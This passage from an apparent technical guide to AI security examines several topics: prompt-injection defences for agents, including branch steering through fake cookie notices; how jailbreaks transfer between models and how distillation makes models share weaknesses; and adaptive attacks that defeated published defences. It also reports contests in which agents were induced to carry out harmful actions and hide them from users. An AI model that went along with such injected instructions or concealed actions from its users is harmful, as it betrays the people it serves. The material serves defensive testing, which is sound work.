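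Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can explicitly approve particular untrusted data. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file, so a person has to confirm the payment or other software has to compare it with an order.

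These figures come from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of its attacks overwrite information the agent needs for the user's task, so the agent would fail that task even with a perfect defence. This affects measurements of usefulness during an attack, but not the table above.

Labels can also miss information that leaks when a program does not act. Suppose a program changes a public setting only if a customer's balance is below a certain amount. Anyone who sees the setting unchanged learns that the balance is at least that amount. CaMeL marks the setting as secret only if the change happens, so it misses this leak. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that their system tracks such cases correctly.

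### Agents that use a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo's tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

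An attacker still cannot add a step to these plans, but he can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. The researchers call this branch steering. Many plans tell the agent to close any cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one can make the agent click through to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code may not help, because the attacker can write the false notice into the code too. Small changes to the image can also fool a second model that checks the click.

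*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) describes a defence that checks the requests an agent sends to websites against a list of approved operations. It can distinguish, for example, between reading a forum and posting on it. But it cannot yet judge the meaning of free text in a permitted request, so an agent that is allowed to post messages could still post the wrong one.

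## Checking whether one attack breaks many models, and whether variety helps

A company worried about depending on one model can run a second beside it. This helps against an attacker only if the attacker has to defeat both models and the attack that breaks one does not break the other. Attacks often transfer between models, so the company needs to measure how often they transfer between these two before relying on the second.

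### Why an attack made for one model works on another

Researchers have known since 2014 that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others. In 2023, a method called GCG found text strings that jailbroke open models, meaning that the models answered requests their developers had trained them to refuse. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Claude. But in 2024, two teams altered images to jailbreak vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and their attacks worked on the models they were made for but did not seem to work on other models.

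Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model turns an input *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), its internal representation, and then computes its answer as *w* · φ(*x*). A second model stores the same information in rotated form, as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same answer to every input, and any change to the input harms them equally. If an attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the answers shift by

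*w* · δ in the first model and *w* · (*Q*δ) in the second.

If the rotation is random and the representation has 4,096 numbers, an attack tuned to the first model shifts the second by only about 1.2% as much on average, and half the time in the wrong direction.

Many vision-language models insert a picture's numbers directly among the internal numbers of a language model, so altering a picture is more like interfering inside the model than changing its text. To test this idea, Gupta and colleagues developed text attacks on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, but sharing the part that processes images made little difference. Image attacks could also transfer, but only between models whose internal representations were closely aligned.

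Two products can have aligned representations because they contain the same encoder. Many vision-language models use a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single pattern that can be added to many pictures and works across CLIP models, datasets and tasks. An attacker who develops such a pattern on a public encoder does not need access to the products built on it.

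However, fooling the encoder does not always fool the whole product. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different encoders concentrate on different parts of the same picture, and that the language model may rely on other parts when it writes its answer. Both differences make attacks transfer less well. A shared encoder suggests a common weakness but does not prove one, so defenders should test the finished product.

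Models that share no parts can also become similar through training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. For very similar models, a jailbreak's strength against one was always a good predictor of its success against the other. For less similar models, it was sometimes a poor predictor.

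The researchers then made models more similar through distillation. They trained a student model on the teacher's answers to harmless instructions, mixed with some of the student's own refusals. Jailbreaks developed on the student after this training worked better on the teacher than those developed before it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves and never showed the student how the teacher responds to harmful requests.

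These explanations are compatible. Common data can lead models to similar answers, and a common encoder or teacher can also make their internal representations similar. But large language models usually differ in data, architecture and training at once, and these experiments do not separate the causes well enough to show how much each contributes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing models' ordinary mistakes is much easier than attacking every model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

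| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a different measure of overlapping mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They too found, in more than 130 models, that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*.

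Shared mistakes limit what a company can gain from asking several models and taking the most common answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

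None of this proves that one attack would break all the models, because a badly written question can lead them all to the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some questions every model chose the same answer, while on others agreement was close to chance, which suggests that how often models share a wrong answer depends a lot on the question.

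The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose it is wrong for 2% of questions, and two models each score 95%. Up to two fifths of the answers marked wrong would then be correct, and the models would agree on those. This would also make agreement rise with accuracy, because better models make fewer real mistakes.

An attacker searches for unusual inputs, so two models that make the same ordinary mistakes, such as confusing the same legal terms, may still need different jailbreaks. Models that make quite different ordinary mistakes may also contain the same backdoor.

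### Counting the attacks that break a pool

A more direct measure is the number of different attacks that an attacker needs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) for a pool of models as

SAR = (smallest number of distinct attacks that together break the chosen share of the pool) / (number of models in the pool)

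An attack here is one altered input, such as a harmful request with extra text added. The researchers calculate the measure for each request and average the results. If no set of attacks can break the chosen share, they set SAR to 1.

The table shows an invented pool of five models, A to E, and all the attacks available against them.

| Attack | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks | breaks | breaks | – | – |
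| 2 | – | – | – | breaks | breaks |
| 3 | – | breaks | breaks | breaks | – |

Attack 1 alone breaks three of the five models, so SAR for a target of three models is 1/5, or 0.2. No single attack breaks four, but attacks 1 and 2 together break all five, so SAR is 2/5, or 0.4, for a target of four or five. SAR for the whole pool would be 0.2 if one attack broke every model, and 1 if every model needed its own attack. Every model can be broken in all three cases, so the models' separate attack success rates would all be 100% and would not show the difference.

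Real models accept far too many possible inputs for anyone to write out the full table. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure, which takes the best attack it can find at each step:

1. Search for one input that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Count that attack and remove the models it broke.
3. If the search breaks none of them, attack one model by itself. If that also fails, set the model aside.
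4. Repeat until the chosen share of the pool is broken or no models remain.

The result can be too high but never too low. If the procedure finds three attacks that break the chosen share, the smallest possible number is three or fewer. The smallest number might be below three because the search missed a more powerful input or because the procedure chose a poor combination. In the table, attacks 1 and 3 each break three models. If the procedure starts with attack 3, it needs two more attacks to break A and E, for a total of three, although two would be enough.

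The researchers prove a limit on this error. If each search finds an input that breaks at least α times as many models as the best input would, and the target is τ models, the procedure uses at most 1 + ln(τ)/α times the smallest number of attacks. For six models, that is 2.8 times with perfect searches (α = 1) and 4.6 times with α = 0.5. Nobody can observe α in practice, so the limit cannot be used to certify any particular estimate.

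For a defender, this means the estimate errs in the dangerous direction. A high number may show only that the tester's search was weak.

### What happened after distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They compared a pool whose networks differed only in their random starting weights, one whose networks also differed in training data and settings, and one whose networks differed in architecture as well. At the smallest attack size shown, the pool with different architectures was much more robust than the other two. But some of those architectures may simply be harder to attack individually.

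They then tested language models before and after training on text written by DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on text from Anthropic's Claude Opus. One pool had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The table gives the mean number of attacks per request, which is the published SAR value multiplied by the pool size.

| Pool | Share to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
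|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number fell every time, but by very different amounts. Training on DeepSeek-R1's text reduced it by 6% in the six-model pool and 25% in the eight-model pool. Training on Claude Opus text reduced it by a further 44% in the six-model pool and 6% in the eight-model pool. Even before distillation, half of the six-model pool needed little more than one attack, so those models already had much in common.

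The experiment has no control group trained on unshared data, so it does not establish that the common teacher caused the decline. Fine-tuning on almost any text might weaken a model's refusals. Suppose it weakened D and E in the table so much that any attack broke them. Attack 1 would then break all five models, and the number of attacks needed would fall from two to one, even if the models had no teacher in common. To test this, the researchers could fine-tune each model on the same amount of text, using a different teacher for each. If the number of attacks needed fell just as much, the common teacher would not be the explanation.

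A test with ten smaller models addresses part of this objection. The SAR for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests the models came to share more weaknesses, but the two percentages measure different things, and a small change in individual models can sometimes let an attacker succeed with one fewer attack.

The six-model pool's starting figure of 3.26 does not necessarily measure resistance to jailbreaks. The appendix describes the original models as base models without safety training, and such models may fail to give a harmful answer because they are bad at following requests. The paper also refers inconsistently to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and to 100 and 25 test requests.

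The main results come from one kind of attack, which adds a string of text to the request. The researchers report the same trend with three other methods, one of which rewrites the whole request in ordinary language. The comparison for that method is less reliable because they chose the requests separately for the original and the distilled models. Because every figure is an upper estimate, a lower figure for the distilled models could also mean that the search for attacks worked better on them.

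SAR also depends on the number of models in the pool. Its lowest possible value is 1 divided by that number, which is 0.17 for six models and 0.13 for eight, so a single attack that breaks every model gives a different score in each pool. A defender comparing pools should therefore look at the number of attacks as well as the ratio. The defender should also report separately any models that nobody could break, because otherwise a SAR of 1 could mean either that every model needs its own attack or that no attack worked.

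Together with Angell and colleagues' experiment, the results make it plausible that students of the same teacher model acquire similar weaknesses. This may be because imitating the same teacher leads them to process requests in similar ways. That explanation is simpler than subliminal learning, the transfer of hidden traits through unrelated text, which is probably not the main reason because it mostly requires the teacher and student to have the same base model.

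### When variety helps

Two models with no common weakness can be less safe than one, as with two operating systems. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of breaking each model. The table compares three models that fail independently, three that share half of the risk, and three identical ones. When the models share half of the risk, there is a 10% chance that the attack hits a common flaw and breaks all three, and the rest of each model's risk is independent.

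| Attacker needs to break | Independent models | Half the risk shared | Identical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

For independent models, the first figure is 1 − 0.8³ and the second is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³.

If three models each have access to the same customer records, an attacker needs to breach only one, and variety more than doubles the chance of success. If the models vote on whether to make a payment, the attacker must breach two, and variety roughly halves that chance. Variety helps most when all three must approve the payment, but a shared flaw also does the most damage in that case. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw, the attacker's chance of getting all three approvals rises from 0.8% to 10.1%.

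Variety can help or hurt, depending on the attacker's goal. If all three models must approve a payment, a thief has to fool every one, but a saboteur who wants to block legitimate payments only has to make one refuse. Honest customers are also blocked more often. If each model independently rejects 2% of legitimate payments by mistake, together they reject 5.9%.

A majority vote also helps only if each model is more likely to resist the attack than to be broken by it. If an attack has a 70% chance of breaking each independent model, it has a 78% chance of breaking at least two of the three. Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit. With ten separate attempts at the original 20%, the attacker has an 89% chance of getting past identical models and a 67% chance of winning a vote among independent ones. A system that relies on voting therefore needs a limit on attempts, or an alarm when the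 models disagree.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers tried variety in ordinary software long before they tried it with AI models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. The usual argument for this method assumed the programs would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of tests.

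If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results when the computer rounded the numbers. The students had not copied from one another, and the common failures involved programs from both universities.

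The published counts also imply that, averaged over every possible group of three programs, at least two would have failed on about 37 tests in a million. A single program failed on 702 on average, so voting would have made random failures at least 19 times rarer. That is much less than the theory promised, because if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 1 test in a million. Voting could be worthless against an attacker, who needs to find only one input on which two programs fail.

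Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for extremely reliable systems, no practical experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently.

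Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can now write extra versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. But those versions may be less varied. If one model writes all of them, they may share mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that having another capable model write some of the versions would remove only some of those shared mistakes.

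### Training models to have different weaknesses

Developers can deliberately train models to differ. Several methods, including ADP, DVERGE and TRS, train a group of classifiers together and reward them for differing in ways that should make attacks harder to transfer. TRS, for example, trains the models so that their gradients point in different directions. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error fastest, so an attack built on one model does less harm to another whose gradient points elsewhere.

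This helps less against an attacker who can target both models at once. Suppose the two gradients have equal length and are at right angles. A small change along the first gradient does not affect the second model, but a change of the same size halfway between the two gradients has 1/√2, or 71%, of the full effect on both models. With three such models, an attacker can still achieve 58% of the full effect on each. These methods also require control over the training of every model, so a company that buys access to two hosted models can't use them.

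Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when one dataset can produce several models that rarely all fail on the same input. They distinguish failures caused by random choices during training, such as a model's starting weights, from failures caused by a lack of necessary examples in the data. Training more models with fresh random choices can help with the first kind, but all the models will probably fail together if the data lack the necessary examples.

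If one kind of request makes up one example in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 random examples has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer needs about 46,000 examples to reduce that chance to 1%, and training more models on the original 10,000 would not change it. Splitting a large dataset among the models can make their failures independent, but it reduces accuracy, as Levine and Feizi found.

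A shared pretrained model causes a similar problem. Suppose one base model in ten has a flaw that makes any fine-tuned version fail on a certain input 90% of the time, while versions of the others fail 1% of the time. If three companies use the same randomly chosen base, all three fail on that input 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if each picks its base independently. Each company's own risk is 9.9% either way, so none of them would notice the difference by testing only its own system.

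Cohen and colleagues' theory deals with errors that arise by chance, so it does not cover an attacker who looks for gaps in the data.

### Choosing a second model

Suppose the shop from the earlier threat model wants a second model to approve the refunds that its assistant proposes. It could choose one as follows:

1. Decide how many models an attacker must beat. Here he must beat both, so variety can help. If the shop wanted only a spare for outages, he would need to beat whichever model was running, and he might cause an outage to reach the weaker one.
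2. Compare their origins. The shop should look for a different base model, teacher, encoder and source of fine-tuning data, and check that both models don't depend on the same gateway or host. A different brand is not enough. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.
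3. Compare their mistakes on the shop's own cases. People should check the correct answers first. The shop should look especially for bad refunds that both models accept, because a reviewer is of little use if it has the same blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they marked mistakes they shared as correct.
4. Attack both models. The testers should develop attacks on each model and try them on the other, then search for inputs that break both. If an attack breaks the assistant 20% of the time and half of the successful attacks also break the reviewer, the attacker gets his refund 10% of the time, compared with 4% if the reviewer's failures were independent. If 50 attacks break the assistant and none of them breaks the reviewer, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of attacks from the same source would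 transfer. The estimate does not cover attacks designed for both models.
5. Compare the second model with simpler protection. A rule in ordinary software that limits refunds to the amount the customer paid has no language model for an attacker to fool. The second model is worth its cost only for decisions that such rules can't make, such as whether a complaint is believable.
6. Repeat the tests when either model changes. A supplier may replace the base model or train on a competitor's outputs without telling its customers, so two models that were different last year may no longer be.

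## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

If 50 attacks fail against the shop's reviewing model, the shop has learned only how the model handles similar attacks. An attacker who knows how the model works will design different ones. Researchers call these adaptive attacks, and many defences that looked nearly perfect in ordinary tests have failed against them. Tests with random errors are even less informative, as a simple classifier can show.

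### Why surviving noise proves so little

A linear classifier multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *w* · *x*. It gives one label if the score is above a threshold and another if it is below. If somebody adds a change δ of length ε to the input, the score moves by

*w* · δ = ε‖*w*‖ cos θ

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights and θ is the angle between the change and the weights.

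An attacker who knows the weights points the change along them, so cos θ is 1 and the score moves by ε‖*w*‖. Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction. If one of *d* perpendicular axes runs along the weights, the squares of the noise's cosines with those axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√*d*, and the score moves by only about ε‖*w*‖/√*d*. The worst change moves the score about √*d* times as far as a typical random change of the same length. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so √*d* is about 388.

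Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that much the same factor applies to nonlinear classifiers, such as deep networks, wherever the boundary between two labels is nearly flat. Their measurements on four image networks fitted the theory closely. They also considered an attacker who can use only *m* randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the shortest one that works. With 1% of the directions, that is only ten times as long, which may still be too small to see. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

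The factor of 388 does not apply to text, because changes in wording have no natural scale of length. Sampling still differs from searching, however. Random spelling mistakes test how a language model handles input from careless users, while an attacker searches for the one wording that works.

### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. It looks for weights θ that make the following as small as possible:

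min over θ of the average, over examples (*x*, *y*), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Here *L* is the model's error on input *x* when the right answer is *y*. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most harmful change within the limit ε. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered examples. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it by repeatedly moving the input slightly in the direction that increases the error. With ten such steps, each example takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Testing also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluated only a quarter of its smaller test sets because a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes.

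*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of the four groups. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The attack can change each colour value by up to the stated number of steps on a scale of 255. The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

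| Dataset | Models | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 30 | 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model was right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5% of unaltered pictures, so honest users get about 13 times as many errors from the robust model. If attacks always fool the ordinary model and every error does the same damage, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of the pictures are attacks. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as any other, that threshold falls to about 0.08%.

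These accuracies are upper estimates, because a better attack could lower them. They also apply to only one size of change, and a model that leads at 8 steps may not lead at 12. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore recommends measuring robustness over a range of sizes and stating how many passes through the model the attack used.

### A guarantee based on noise

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that no small change to an input can alter the answer. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and returns the most common label. Let *p*A be a lower limit on the probability of that label and *p*B an upper limit on the probability of any other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than this radius can alter the answer:

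*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula follows because a change of length *r* shifts all the noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's z-score from 1.28 to 1.28 − *r*/σ and raises the runner-up's from −1.28 to −1.28 + *r*/σ. Both z-scores reach zero, where each label has a probability of 50%, when *r* = 1.28σ = 0.64.

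That radius is a very small change to a photograph. If colour values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 on a picture with 150,528 values has a length of about 194. The classifier in the example withstands such noise nine times out of ten, but the proof covers only changes one 300th as long. Bunzel's ImageNet tests allow each value to change by up to four steps, which can add up to a length of 6.1, also far outside the radius.

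More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the picture harder to recognise. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's experiments on ImageNet, 49% of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified against any change shorter than 0.5. Certification is also slow, because the system has to estimate *p*A by sampling. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the system can be 99.9% confident only that *p*A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that limits the radius to about 1.2.

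As with certificates against poisoning, the certified answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the size of the region around the altered picture that is certified for the attacker's label. An attacker can also make changes larger than the certificate covers. Rotating a photograph changes many pixel values, and putting a sticker on a road sign changes a few by a lot, but a person would still recognise the object.

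The limit makes little sense for language models, because the attacker writes the whole harmful request, or the whole web page that an agent reads, and the text doesn't have to resemble a legitimate original. The guarantee also doesn't cover backdoored weights or stolen passwords.

### How published defences failed

Most defences have no proof behind them, so their designers rely on tests. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Many attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change to the input, so these attacks failed and the defences appeared to work. But the harmful changes still existed, and an attacker could find them by searching in another way.

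Researchers then began to check new defences for five typical signs of this problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obstructed gradients. A checklist tests for flaws found in earlier defences, so it can miss a different flaw in a new one.

Later designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had tried such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

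Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Some of the defences add instructions that remind the model which text to trust. Two of these let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Separate filters did no better, except for one that held the rate to 71%. Another defence, MELON, depends partly on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks designed without knowledge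 of it succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest against some of the defences. On a selected set of tasks, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The contest counted a success by any participant, so this doesn't show that one expert is better than the automated search.

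Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. When they attacked filters, their search program also had access to the filter's confidence score, which real attackers often don't have. The results refute the claim that these defences are secure against a determined attacker, but they don't show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues say filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

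### The case for raising the attacker's costs

Defenders reply that a safeguard is worth having if it makes attacks slow, expensive and easy to notice. Recent evidence shows that some safeguards do slow attacks down. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute used to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, in minutes, but later needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

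The cost of finding a jailbreak also differs greatly between companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by experts on four leading models in July 2026. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A low cost is strong evidence that a model is weak, but because the tests excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, finding no jailbreak is much weaker evidence that a model is secure.

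Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of screening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate model. The system combines the scores from both to decide whether to stop the answer. In a month of real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

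Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. They found one serious weakness, but no attack obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. An earlier version had also resisted universal jailbreaks in the paid programme, but experts outside the programme found some universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

One weakness in 198,000 attempts is a low rate, but one finding is too few to compare the new system confidently with Anthropic's older one. The older system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also protected different models, which makes them harder to compare. The saving in computing is much clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% as much as the old one.

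Public contests show why the success rate per attempt can be misleading. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attempt succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios counted, and against Opus in 13. Repeated attempts may also explain the success rates near 100% in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier contest.

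For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the attackers did not run out of ideas. However, they knew more than real attackers usually do, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take.

Detection can make persistence expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a monitor catches 10% of failed attempts and closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before he loses an account is

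0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 4.8%

so he needs about 21 accounts on average. Without the monitor, he could make the 200 or so attempts he needs from one account. The monitor helps most if new accounts require money or proof of identity.

An attacker may be able to practise on a model other than his target, for example his own copy of an open model. The attacks most likely to work on other models are those that beat the best-defended model, but such successes are rare. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, the best-defended. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44–81% of the time.

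### A test protocol

The shop could test its refund reviewer, or any other defence, as follows:

1. State the threat model, as for the backdoored download. Here the attacker can send messages as a customer and wants a refund he is not owed, but he cannot change the shop's software.
2. Give the testers full knowledge. They should see the reviewer's instructions, code and scores, and its weights if possible. An attacker may obtain these through a leak or work them out, and MELON's results show how much a secret can flatter a defence. Testers can run a second test with less knowledge to find out how much the secrecy contributes.
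3. Fix a budget in attempts, working hours and computing costs, and use the same one for every defence in a comparison. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many published comparisons let each attack keep its own search settings, so differences in budget can affect the ranking. Some of the budget should pay for people and some for automated search.
4. Report the worst result. If one attack breaks cases 1 to 60 out of 100 and another breaks cases 61 to 90, the defence failed in 90 cases, although neither attack alone succeeded in more than 60. A person should check the successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that mistakes by an automatic judge accumulate with repeated attempts. If it wrongly reports success 1% of the time, 400 failed attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one false success.
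5. Show how success grows with attempts. The table compares two invented defences that look the same after one attempt. In the first, every case has a 1% chance of failing each time. In the second, one case in 20 has a 20% chance of failing each time and the others never fail.

| Attempts per case | Every case is weak | One case in 20 is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 90 | 60% | 5% |
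| 400 | 98% | 5% |

When no attack succeeds in a test, evaluators also have to report how many attempts they made. After 1,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be just under 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

6. Measure the cost to honest users. A reviewer that rejects every refund would pass all the other tests, so the report should include wrongly rejected refunds, delays and computing costs.
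7. Retest after every change to the model, its instructions or the filter. Repeating the old attacks shows only whether the repair stops them. Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack must take the new version of the defence into account, so the testers need time to design new ones.
8. For a safeguard that many organisations share, add the cost of reusing a success. If finding an attack costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and it works against *N* users, the attacker pays *F*/*N* + *c* for each one. An attack that takes 30 hours at $100 an hour costs $3,000 to find, but only 30 cents per target if it works against 10,000 organisations, plus the cost of using it.

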